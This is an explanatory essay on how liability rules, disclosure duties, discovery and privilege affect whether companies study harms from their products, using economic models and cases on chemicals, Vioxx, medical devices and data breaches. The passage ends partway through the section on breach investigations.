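# How liability law shapes which harms technology companies measure

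## Liability, knowledge and measurement: the basic terms

Liability law determines who must pay when one party harms another. Its defenders justify it largely on the grounds that people who expect to pay for harm take more care to avoid it. The same expectation can change what a company tries to find out about its own products. Courts and regulators often ask what a company knew about a danger, and much of that knowledge comes from research the company chose to do. The issue is most acute for technology companies, which could study many harms at little cost because their products log users' behaviour in detail.

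Analysts at a company that runs a video app propose to match usage logs with a survey of teenage users, which would show whether the app causes some of them to lose sleep. Nobody has sued over this, and no regulator has asked about it. Most of the subject comes down to the company's decision whether to run the study.

### Detecting, recording and disclosing

That decision involves three choices. The first is whether to detect, which means running the study. The second is whether to record the result. The analysts could write it up with numbers and a conclusion, or only mention it in a meeting. The third is whether to disclose what they write to users, a regulator or the press, or keep it inside the company. These choices are separate in practice, so a company may find a harm and keep no record of it, or keep careful records for years and disclose nothing.

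Law can regulate each of them separately. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), a US rule for makers and sellers of consumer goods, requires disclosure. A firm must inform the agency immediately once it has information from which one could reasonably conclude that its product poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. Such information can include test reports and scientific studies, and the firm should not wait for an injury before reporting. On its own, this duty would give a firm a reason never to commission tests, because without the information they produce it would have nothing to report.

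Another clause of the same rule gives firms a reason to detect harms. In judging whether a firm should have reported, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2014) deems it to know what it would have known if it had checked complaints with due care, including what a reasonably quick investigation of a death or grave injury would have found. Ignoring complaints is therefore no defence. The clause has less bearing on a study like the one about sleep, because its examples all start with information that has already reached the firm.

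*Civil Litigation*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the US courts' research agency, explains that parties in common-law countries such as the United States and England must preserve documents that may be relevant to a lawsuit. This duty does not require them to create documents. In 1947 the US Supreme Court predicted that if lawyers had to hand their working papers to the other side, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." An analyst who expects a hostile reader has the same reason to make a phone call instead of writing.

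### Who can be liable, and for what

The two basic rules of liability are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, as defined by a standard the court sets. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as applying mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

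Internal research plays a different role in negligence and strict liability cases. In a negligence case, the court must examine the company's conduct, so a memo about a known risk is central evidence. In a strict liability case, the claimant does not need the memo but must still prove that the company caused the harm. For a harm like lost sleep, the company's own study may be the best available proof. A damaging study is therefore less important to the claimant under strict liability, but it can still hurt the company's defense.

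Claims about products can also allege a design defect or a failure to warn. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so even a unit made exactly as the company intended has it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material, which can electrocute its owner if it tangles in a power line. Failure to warn concerns missing or inadequate instructions and warnings. The agency considers a power tool sold without them defective even if nobody has reported an injury. It does not consider a sharp knife defective, because the sharpness that makes the knife dangerous also makes it useful, and the usefulness outweighs the risk. These definitions apply only to the agency's own statute, and courts use their own tests. Against the video app, a complaint about autoplay at midnight would be a design claim. A complaint that the company never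 mentioned sleep would be a failure-to-warn claim, which would be much easier to make if the company had already measured the effect on sleep.

Users create much of what appears on such an app, so the rules for intermediaries also matter. An intermediary is a company that hosts or carries content made by others, such as a social network or internet provider. Legislatures have protected intermediaries through immunity and safe harbours. Immunity means that a company cannot be liable for a class of claims, whatever it knew. The best-known example is Section 230, a US statute of 1996. A safe harbour protects a company only while it meets stated conditions. In the European Union, as McNamee (2026) of the research group EU DisinfoLab describes the rule, a host is not responsible for illegal content it did not know about, provided that it acts "expeditiously" after a valid notice. Learning of illegal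 content can therefore start the period in which a company must act to keep its safe harbour.

### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is what a person or company in fact knew. The US Supreme Court took the phrase literally in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a dispute over retirement savings. A former Intel employee had three years to sue from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the investments he objected to. Intel's plan administrators had emailed him about disclosures describing those investments, and their records showed that he had repeatedly visited the website hosting many of the disclosures. He testified that he did not remember reading them. The court held unanimously that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of what is in a document he received but did not read. It added that circumstantial evidence can still prove actual knowledge,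 even if the person denies it.

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats someone as knowing because a reasonably diligent person would have learned it. If a heater company receives forty letters about sparks and files them unopened, it lacks actual knowledge of the fault, but a court or agency may still treat it as knowing, depending on the wording of the statute. The retirement law in the Intel case used the word "actual", which excluded constructive knowledge. Under US product safety law, "knowing" covers both actual and constructive knowledge, according to a Consumer Product Safety Commission rule (2013).

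Wilful blindness lies between the two. The leading US definition comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a competitor's deep fryer abroad, where it bore no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. He missed the competitor's patent and advised that the fryer did not infringe. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. It held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, so indifference to a known risk is not enough.

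Under that standard, a company that never thinks of studying sleep is not wilfully blind, and one that rejects the study because of its cost probably isn't either. A company that sees alarming pilot results and cancels the full study so that nobody can confirm them is at much greater risk of being found wilfully blind. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, would go further and measure what a company could have known by how quickly and reliably its systems could have answered the question. On this proposal, deliberately suppressing a cheap and accurate test could itself be evidence of a guilty state of mind. No court has to accept that, and *Global-Tech* would still require proof that the company believed the bad answer was likely. The proposal does identify a real pressure on technology companies, since failing to run a test becomes harder to explain as the test gets cheaper.

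A company has no mind, so the law must also decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Perrier distinguishes an approach that considers only what the people directing the company know from one that adds together what many employees each know. US product safety law makes it easy to attribute knowledge to a company. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* clause, a company has obtained information once it reaches an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to grasp its significance. A junior analyst's chart could be enough under such a rule, even if no executive ever opened it.

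### How internal documents reach a court

In the United States, the main route to a company's internal documents is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints, lets a party demand any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The material need not be admissible at trial. The rule covers emails, spreadsheets and slide decks, and lawyers can also question employees under oath before trial. A judge may order that confidential research stay sealed, so the plaintiff's lawyers can read documents that the public cannot.

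Immunity can protect a company from discovery as well as damages, because a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case at the outset on the ground that the law allows no such claim. A company that wins at that point usually avoids most of discovery, so its research stays inside the company.

Privilege lets a party withhold certain documents from the other side. Its scope for companies comes largely from *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed dozens of employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege protected what the employees had told the lawyers, because they had spoken at their superiors' direction so that the company could get legal advice. Privilege did not protect the underlying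 facts, so the government could still question the same employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them.

A lawyer's involvement therefore gives the sleep study only limited protection. Privilege may cover a memo asking counsel what the results imply, but it is unlikely to cover the usage logs or a study that the product team would have run anyway. A separate protection covers papers that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation, but a court can order their release if the other side shows substantial need and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and theories from disclosure.

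The judges in *Upjohn* disagreed about how a broad privilege would affect measurement inside companies. The appeals court feared that it would encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court answered that without it the "depth and quality" of internal investigations would suffer. Both courts were predicting how companies would behave, and the Supreme Court supported its prediction with reasoning but no data.

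Most European courts see far fewer internal documents than American courts do. Marcus's *Introduction and General Themes*, a chapter of a treatise on comparative procedure, places the United States at one extreme and observes that no EU member state has discovery as broad; nor does the United Kingdom. Courts on the continent long held that a party need not produce evidence against itself. That principle no longer gives full protection, but disclosure remains narrower than in the United States. Typically a party asks the judge for particular documents, and the judge decides whether to order them. In Germany, according to *Discovery*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a court may order a party to produce specific documents that one of the parties has referred to, but the side with the burden of proof must first substantiate its case without them. This is a serious obstacle for someone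 who suspects that a study exists but cannot name it. *Obtaining Discovery Abroad* points to one exception, claims for damages under competition law, where a 2014 EU directive gave national courts wide powers to order disclosure.

### Four triggers

Legal regimes differ in what, if anything, triggers liability or a penalty. Most fall into four types, and a cautious company lawyer would give different advice about the sleep study under each.

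Under immunity, a company is not liable, whatever it knows. Its lawyer would advise running a study if the business has a use for it, after checking that no likely claim falls outside the immunity. If that is right, the law neither rewards nor punishes research into harms, and the amount of research depends on commercial motives. The check matters because a court may later narrow the immunity, and studies done while the company was immune would still be in its files.

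Other regimes impose liability once the company knows of a problem, as when a safe harbour ends with notice. Lawyers would then advise the company to answer every notice promptly and not look for problems that nobody has reported. The company would probably have a well-staffed complaints desk and do little research. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this strategy only slightly, because it requires that the company deliberately avoid a fact it already thinks likely. The doctrine of constructive knowledge limits it more.

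A lawyer's advice on whether to study a harm is hardest to predict where companies are liable for carelessness or defective products. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend running the study through counsel, and only if management is ready to act on a bad result. A company that finds a problem early can fix it, warn users and show that it took care. If it finds the problem and does nothing, it gives the plaintiff strong evidence. Not doing the study may be safer than that, because courts struggle to judge research that never happened. Shavell lists research and development among the kinds of behaviour that are difficult to include in a standard of care.

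Finally, a company may owe a regulator a duty to assess, which is a legal obligation to look for specified risks and record the result, whether or not anyone has sued. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes this duty on the largest platforms. The company's lawyer would advise it to run the study, document the method, and let counsel edit the report before the regulator reads it. A duty to assess should therefore lead to more studies and more documentation, but not necessarily to candid reports.

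These predictions are inferred from incentives and could be wrong. Product teams often run studies without asking a lawyer, and a company may want to know about a harm because it drives customers away. If liability does discourage companies from looking for harm, companies with immunity should study it more than companies whose liability begins with knowledge. When a rule changes from immunity to knowledge-based liability, companies should do less research or keep it quieter. The comparison is difficult because a large company is subject to several of these regimes at once. An American plaintiff can request a risk assessment the company wrote for a European regulator in discovery, unless privilege or some other rule protects it. A lawyer's advice under one regime therefore depends partly on where else people can sue the company.

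## When finding out about a harm costs more than ignorance

Economists who study accident law treat knowledge of a danger as something a firm can buy. A firm will pay for a study only if it expects acting on the result to save more than the study costs. Liability rules affect the size of that saving, so they also affect how much firms find out.

A hypothetical product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of harm, which a safeguard costing $10 million would reduce to $10 million. If it is safe, it will do no harm and the safeguard would be a waste of money. The firm can find out whether the product is dangerous only by paying $1 million for a conclusive study.

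### When the firm pays for all the harm

Suppose that strict liability applies and every victim receives full compensation. Without the study, the firm can sell the product as it is and pay average damages of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Or it can fit the safeguard just in case for 10 and pay average damages of 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the harm that the safeguard fails to prevent. The safeguard is cheaper, at a total of 12. If the firm does the study, it fits the safeguard only after a bad result, which lowers its average cost to 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 5, so it will do the study.

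Society as a whole also does best this way. Under strict liability the firm pays for the research, the safeguard and the harm, which are the only costs in the example, so whatever saves the firm money saves society the same amount. Shavell gives the general version in his survey of accident law. If a firm spends x on care, and an accident doing harm h then has probability p(x), the firm will minimise x + p(x)h, which is also the total society would want it to minimise.

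*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) and *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) extended this reasoning from safeguards to information. Both articles concluded that strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount about their risks.

### Why the wording of a negligence rule matters

The effect of negligence liability on research depends on how a court defines reasonable care, or "due care", for a firm that did not know about the danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) build on Shavell's article and compare four definitions in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

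The differences are easiest to see if the chance of danger is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Selling the product unchanged costs society an average of 10, and fitting the safeguard just in case costs 11, so a firm that knows nothing more should not fit it. With a study, the firm can fit the safeguard only if the product is dangerous, which lowers the average cost to society to 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2. The study is therefore worth 8 to society, before subtracting its price.

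A court might judge the firm by the true danger, whatever the firm knew. An ignorant firm then pays 10, either for a safeguard it may not need or in average damages. A firm that has done the study spends an average of 1 on safeguards and owes nothing more, because it took due care. The victims bear the remaining harm, which also averages 1. The study is therefore worth 9 to the firm but only 8 to society, because part of the firm's gain comes from not paying for harm that the victims still suffer. The firm would buy the study even at a price of 8.5, which is why Kaplow and Shavell think negligence liability can produce too much information-gathering.

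A court might instead judge the firm by what it actually knew. A firm that skipped the study and left the product alone acted sensibly on the information it had, so it pays nothing. A firm that did the study must add the safeguard if the result is bad, which costs it 1 on average. The study is therefore worth −1 to the firm, which would refuse it even if it were free. Society then bears a cost of 10, instead of the 3 it would bear if the firm did a study costing 1.

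| Rule, with a 0.1 chance of danger | Firm's average cost if ignorant | Firm's average cost if informed, before paying for the study | Value of the study to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Negligence judged by the true danger | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Negligence where failing to study is itself careless | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Negligence judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 1 | −1 |

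Under Bajtelsmit and Thistle's remaining version, which avoids both errors, a court expects a firm to have done a study only if the study's value to society justified its cost. A firm would not be faulted for skipping a study that would have cost 8.5, but it would be for skipping one that would have cost 1. The court would, however, have to estimate the cost and value of research that had not been done.

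A court that holds a firm only to its actual knowledge is close to the last row of the table. A court that also counts constructive knowledge, meaning what the firm should have known, is closer to the rows above. But even judging a firm by what it knew does not always reward ignorance. With the original 0.2 chance of danger, an ignorant firm taking reasonable care would have to fit the safeguard every time, at a cost of 10. Doing the study first would reduce the expected cost to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. Ignorance is cheaper when the risk looks so remote that a reasonable firm that hadn't done the study would do nothing about it.

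### What happens when firms must publish their results

A law might require firms to disclose whatever they find, as the US duty to report product hazards does. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models how such a duty affects firms' research into product risks. It begins with firms that are not liable, so consumers bear any harm themselves and will pay less for a product they think is risky. Consumers know how much risk varies among products in general, but cannot observe a particular product's risk or tell whether its maker has studied it.

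If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of silent firms, but only up to a point, because some of them never did a study, and firms with bad results can hide among those. In an earlier model by the economist Sanford Grossman, firms could not hide this way because every firm was assumed to know the quality of its own product. The safest of the silent firms would speak up to separate itself from the rest, then the next safest would do the same, and so on down.

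Firms do fewer studies when they have to disclose the results, for two reasons. First, a firm with a bad result must publish it and lose sales. Second, consumers are less suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing. If they trust the law to prevent concealment, they take silence to mean that the firm doesn't know the risk, and assume that its product carries only an average one. Under voluntary disclosure, they would suspect worse.

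Whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure is better for the public depends on the size of their effects, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that settles it. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. Consumers benefit from that extra research only when the results are good, because firms withhold the bad ones. Firms may also do too little research under mandatory disclosure because they cannot capture all the benefit their customers get from being better informed. If demand is linear, a firm's gain from a study is exactly half of society's.

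In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms choose their level of care before they learn how much harm the product could do, so a study can change who buys the product and at what price but cannot make it safer. For the invented product above, though, nearly all the value of the study lay in knowing when to fit the safeguard. When firms can use what they learn to make a product safer, losing a study probably harms society more than the model implies.

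Their conclusions are the same under negligence. Firms take due care and therefore owe no damages, so consumers still bear the harm and react to news about it.

Strict liability changes the result, because consumers who expect full compensation have no reason to care how risky the product is. Publishing a study or hiding it makes no difference to the firm's profits, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. The firm still wants the information, because it pays the damages and can set its price to match. A more dangerous product becomes more expensive, so fewer people buy it, even if none of them has read the study.

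Polinsky and Shavell note an exception for products that consumers can make safer by using them carefully, such as a drug that has fewer side effects when taken with meals. A firm selling such a product benefits from publishing even a bad result. It pays for the harm and also loses some sales if precautions are a nuisance, so it wants customers to take the precautions that are worth the trouble. A larger doubt is whether damages can fully compensate for harm. Few parents would be indifferent to a risk to their child just because they would receive money. If money does not make up for the harm, bad news will reduce sales even under strict liability, and the firm will again have a reason to hide it.

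In principle, a government could avoid this problem by ordering firms to do the right studies and publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell think regulators know too little to do this well. They point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require a test of how long the brake cables last.

### How insurance can make a study worthless

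The analysis so far assumes that the firm cares only about its average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a firm that also dislikes risk and can buy liability insurance. Under strict liability, such a firm can be better off without a study, even a free one.

Suppose the invented product has its original 0.2 chance of being dangerous, but the safeguard, which still costs 10, now cuts the harm only from 100 to 88. A firm that hasn't studied the product would leave it as it is and buy full insurance for 20, the average harm. If the firm has done a study and the insurer knows the result, the premium will reflect it. A firm with a safe product pays nothing, while a firm with a dangerous one pays 10 for the safeguard and 88 for insurance, or 98 in total. The average cost is 0.2 × 98 = 19.6, so the study saves 0.4 on average. But a firm that does the study has a one-in-five chance of having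 to pay 98, and many managers would rather skip the study and pay 20.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "classification risk", the risk that a firm discovers it belongs to the expensive group. A study is worthless to the firm whenever this risk outweighs the savings from choosing better safeguards. With the original safeguard, the study cut average costs from 12 to 4, not counting the price of the study itself, so only an extremely cautious firm would have turned it down.

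The effect also depends on the insurance contract. An insurer could charge every firm the same premium and give a rebate to firms that discover a danger and pay for the extra care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that such a policy removes the classification risk and makes the study worthwhile again. In earlier work, they found that information also kept its value when insurers could not tell which customers had it.

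Refusing the study may not be a mistake in this model. Under strict liability, Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that the study is worth exactly as much to society as to the firm, because they count the firm's dislike of risk as a real social cost. That makes sense for a doctor in private practice but is less convincing for a large listed company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms. Insurance is therefore probably a minor reason for such a company to avoid research. Its outside directors may not bear much of the risk either. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay anything themselves.

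### What the models assume about courts

Bajtelsmit and Thistle state the most important assumption, that "the courts work perfectly." Economists need some version of it to show that strict liability gives firms the right incentives. Whenever a product hurts someone, a court has to identify the harm, trace it to the product and make the firm pay damages exactly equal to the harm.

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the field, sets out similar conditions for its idealised model. Courts can verify how much care the firm took, the firm and its customers know the same amount about the risk before the sale, and the firm receives no private information between the sale and the harm. A company running an app is far from meeting the last condition, because it collects data about its users every day after they install the app.

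The assumption can fail because victims do not sue. In an example from Shavell's survey, an activity is certain to do 100 of harm unless the injurer takes a precaution, which costs 1 and reduces the probability to 1 in 100. Suing would cost the victim 200. Since nobody will spend 200 to recover 100, the injurer ignores the precaution and society loses 100. If victims were certain to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the average social cost would be 1 + 0.01 × (100 + 200) = 4, including the occasional lawsuit. Legal costs on this scale are plausible, since several estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

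Other victims sue but cannot prove what caused their injury, and some never suspect the product at all. A good lawyer can tell a firm how likely these outcomes are. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish advice about the errors a court will probably make from advice about what the firm would owe if the court made none. They conclude that firms buy too much advice about errors under both negligence and strict liability. Such advice can save a firm money without preventing any harm.

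### When the study is also the evidence

Suppose the invented product again has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous and a good safeguard, and strict liability still applies, but victims must prove that the product harmed them. They succeed 5% of the time if the firm has done no study, and 60% of the time if it has a study in its files, because they can obtain it through discovery.

Without the study, the average harm from selling the product as it is remains 20, but the firm expects to pay for only 5% of it, or 1. Fitting the safeguard just in case would cost 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 10.1, so the firm leaves the product unchanged.

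If the firm does the study and gets a bad result, it expects to pay 0.6 × 100 = 60 if it does nothing. Fitting the safeguard reduces this to 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16, so the firm fits it. The study costs 1 and the probability of a bad result is 0.2, so the average cost of studying is 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.2. This is now more than four times the cost of not studying, so a firm that cares only about its costs will not do the study.

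| | Firm pays | Victims bear | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim paid, no study | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Every victim paid, study | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Victims must prove their case, no study | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Victims must prove their case, study | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5 |

Society bears 20 instead of 5, and almost all of it falls on people who receive no compensation. The product, the safeguard and the study are the same as before. The firm's decision reverses because its own research is the victims' best evidence. If victims could prove 60% of their cases whether or not the firm had done a study, an ignorant firm would fit the safeguard just in case and pay 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 11.2, so it would prefer to do the study and pay 4.2.

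This result depends little on the price of the study. Even if the study were free, a firm that did it would still face costs of 3.2, compared with 1 if it stayed ignorant. So although technology companies can study many harms cheaply, a firm in this position would not do so just because the price was low.

The firm would not save money by doing the study and keeping no record of it, even if victims then still won only 5% of the time. After a bad result, it would expect to pay 5 if it did nothing and 10.5 if it fitted the safeguard, so it would do nothing. The study would bring its average cost to 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, which is still more than the cost of staying ignorant, and nobody would be any safer. The risk of losing in court leads a firm that knows about the danger to fit the safeguard, but it also gives the firm a reason not to find out.

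The example leaves out the benefits of a clean result, which the firm would get 80% of the time. Such a result could increase sales, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, or help the firm defeat unfounded claims. If it were worth more than 4 to the firm, studying would become the cheaper choice again. A clean result might well be worth that much to a company that sells child car seats, but it is worth less to a company whose customers do not think about safety when they choose its product.

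The 5% and 60% are also invented, and the result depends heavily on the 5%. If the other numbers stay the same, ignorance is cheaper only while victims can prove fewer than 21% of their cases without the study, since 0.21 × 20 = 4.2. When a battery explodes, it leaves debris that any engineer can examine, so its maker gains little by not testing it. But lost sleep and cancers that appear decades after exposure have many possible causes, and the victim may have no good evidence except what the company collected. If the theory is right, companies will do the least research on harms that only they can trace. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has made this argument about the makers of toxic chemicals.

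## Evidence from chemicals, medicines, medical devices and data breaches

### Chemicals that nobody tested

To win damages in an American court, a worker who develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent must prove the exposure and produce scientific research showing that the solvent can cause the disease. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this burden of proof makes manufacturers nearly immune from liability as long as they stay ignorant. The manufacturer is in the best position to run the tests, and if it doesn't, victims and government laboratories probably won't either, so the claim fails. A manufacturer that tests its product and finds a danger creates the evidence a victim needs to sue it.

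Wagner blames manufacturers for only some of the questions that science leaves open. Proving with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take six million rodents, so nobody will ever do it. But many questions stay open only because nobody has paid for an answer. In the mid-1990s, an animal cancer test cost $2 million to $4 million, and one or two much simpler tests were enough for a first screening. Courts place the burden of both kinds of uncertainty on the victim.

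American courts recognise a duty to test products in proportion to their possible risks, but this duty does not help victims who cannot prove causation, and they often cannot prove it because the tests were never done. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research matched the best scientific knowledge of its time, but others do not. Even where the defence exists, a company whose testing falls slightly short of that standard loses it and has produced evidence against itself. Wagner also faults Shavell's 1992 analysis of strict liability for assuming that victims have evidence other than the manufacturer's tests.

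Her broadest evidence is a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals sold without specific regulation. The figure was 38% for pesticides and 25% for drugs, which generally had to be tested before sale. Drug makers get sued too, so a legal requirement to test seems able to outweigh any discouragement from liability. The survey cannot show that liability caused the gap for the other chemicals, because companies would have reasons not to test even if nobody could sue. Wagner herself notes that long-term tests are expensive, customers rarely ask about them, and competitors can use the published results for free.

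Wagner also gathered data on 43 chemicals covered by a US right-to-know law. The number of patents mentioning a chemical had almost no relationship to the number of long-term animal studies of it (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). The number of studies of exposed people had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of published court cases about the chemical, which Wagner took as a sign that research brings lawsuits. Animal studies showed no such correlation with court cases, which she found puzzling. Lawsuits can also lead to research, as the legal scholar Joseph Sanders found in the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, where mass lawsuits attracted scientists and funding. A chemical that injures many people would also attract both researchers and lawyers. Wagner's 43 chemicals were not a random sample.

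Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons. Where it could, it checked the remaining tampons in the customer's box against the manufacturing specifications, but by the time of a later trial it had still not studied whether tampons had anything to do with vaginal infections. When toxic shock syndrome broke out in 1980, government scientists took only three to four weeks to do the study that identified the bacterium responsible and linked it to tampons. In a case about DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, a jury found that the manufacturers had never tested it on pregnant mice and that such tests would have shown that it could cause cancer.

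These cases come from lawsuits that became famous, so they cannot show how most manufacturers behave. They also fit Wagner's theory imperfectly, because ignorance did not shield the companies from liability. Courts awarded punitive damages over tampons and breast implants partly because manufacturers had hidden bad results or avoided testing. Avoiding a study protects a company only until someone else does one. Wagner concedes that nobody can yet prove that liability rules make manufacturers avoid learning about hazards. She also limits her claim to harms that appear late and have several possible causes, the same harms for which the economic theory predicts the least research.

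Judges can make a lack of evidence about harm more valuable to a company by splitting a trial in two and hearing the evidence on causation first. *Scientific Gerrymandering & Bifurcation* (Kuh, Edwards and McDonald, 2021) describes how a federal judge did this in a case about the weedkiller Roundup. He restricted what the jury could hear in the first phase about the manufacturer Monsanto's alleged efforts to influence the science. If a jury in such a trial finds the scientific evidence too weak, the case ends before the jury learns whether the company helped to keep it weak.

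### Vioxx and the cost of acting on bad news

The manufacturers Wagner describes mostly decide whether to test their products before anyone suspects a problem. Other companies first learn of a possible danger when millions of people are already using the product. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) analyses what those companies do next, using Merck's painkiller Vioxx as its example. Merck launched Vioxx in 1999. Over the next couple of years, tentative studies suggested that it might increase the risk of heart disease. Merck updated the warnings but kept selling the drug until September 2004, when it withdrew Vioxx because a new study had confirmed the danger. Thousands of lawsuits followed. Similarly, nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it, although the label already mentioned the drug's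 risk. Within a year of the withdrawal, there were close to 15,000 suits.

Heart attacks are common, so a patient who has one after taking a painkiller has little reason to suspect the drug. Withdrawing the drug from the market prevents future injuries and the claims that would follow. But it also serves as a public admission that the drug may be harmful, which alerts everyone who has already taken it, including people whose heart attacks had other causes.

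Suppose a drug has injured 1,000 people and will injure another 100 if it stays on sale for one more year. If the company keeps selling it and nobody suspects the drug, 5% of the injured sue, which makes 55 claims. Withdrawing it would prevent the 100 new injuries, but if half of the first 1,000 victims then sued, the company would face 500 claims. Withdrawal would therefore cost the company $445 million more than keeping the drug on sale if each claim costs $1 million, and $890 million more if each costs $2 million. This is why Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability can make companies recall dangerous products later. Waiting is less attractive if the danger is likely to become known anyway.

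The same reasoning applies to research. A company gains little from a result it would rather not act on, so Ben-Shahar expects companies to do too little research on products they have already sold.

His paper is a preliminary draft of a theoretical model, and Vioxx illustrates the model without testing it. The lawsuits support his premise that withdrawing a drug is expensive, but a withdrawal and the news of the danger usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one prompts the claims. Nothing in the episode shows that fear of lawsuits made Merck do less research. The decisive evidence of the danger came from a search for new benefits, in a study of whether Vioxx could help prevent cancer.

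### Safer devices after lawsuits

Lawyers advise medical device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because the change may look like an admission that the old design was defective. If companies followed this advice strictly, lawsuits would delay safety improvements. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines what device makers actually do during litigation.

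Researchers followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. For each firm, year and type of device, they checked whether the firm had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to sell a new product. They matched these applications with records of multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the pretrial stages of many similar lawsuits together.

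Litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the firms being sued became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Other firms selling the same type of device also cut back, but by less. Applications for other types of device did not fall, even where the technology was closely related. Applications for the litigated type recovered soon after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patenting.

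Lawsuits might be more common for devices that firms already planned to abandon, so Galasso and Luo used two circumstances that changed the likelihood of lawsuits for other reasons. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected reports of injuries and malfunctions for 100 types of device in a database that it never disclosed, while it published most other reports. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell. Both comparisons confirmed that litigation reduces applications. Whether injury reports were public also substantially affected how likely lawsuits were, which supports one of Wagner's premises.

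Galasso and Luo found that the devices firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. They looked at how often injury reports for the new devices involved deaths or injuries, and searched the text of patents for work on safety. The result supports the view that liability makes products safer. So does an older study they cite, by Viscusi and Moore (1993), which found that large US firms with higher liability insurance premiums in the 1980s also spent more on research and development.

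None of this measures how hard companies look for harm. Applications and patents reflect product development, and a firm can spend heavily on development without studying how its existing products injure people. A new device might be safer because of better safety research or because the firm corrected a fault that the lawsuits had already exposed. Firms might also have dropped their riskiest projects, which would make the remaining devices safer on average without any extra research.

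The device study and Wagner's argument can therefore both be right. Galasso and Luo observe firms after a danger has become public enough for many people to sue. At that point a firm gains little from ignorance and a lot from a safer design. Wagner writes about products that nobody has yet linked to any injury, which would not appear in a record of lawsuits.

### Breach investigations without a written report

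After hackers break into a company's computers, the company usually has to investigate, if only to get them out, but it can choose whether to write down what it learns. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied that choice in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, through 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They focused on firms that handle many breaches, and spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

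After a data breach, companies often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the forensic investigators. This is meant to keep the findings out of discovery, through attorney-client privilege or the protection for documents prepared for litigation. It worked for the retailer Target in 2015, when a court protected an investigation done for its lawyers because a separate investigation served its business needs.

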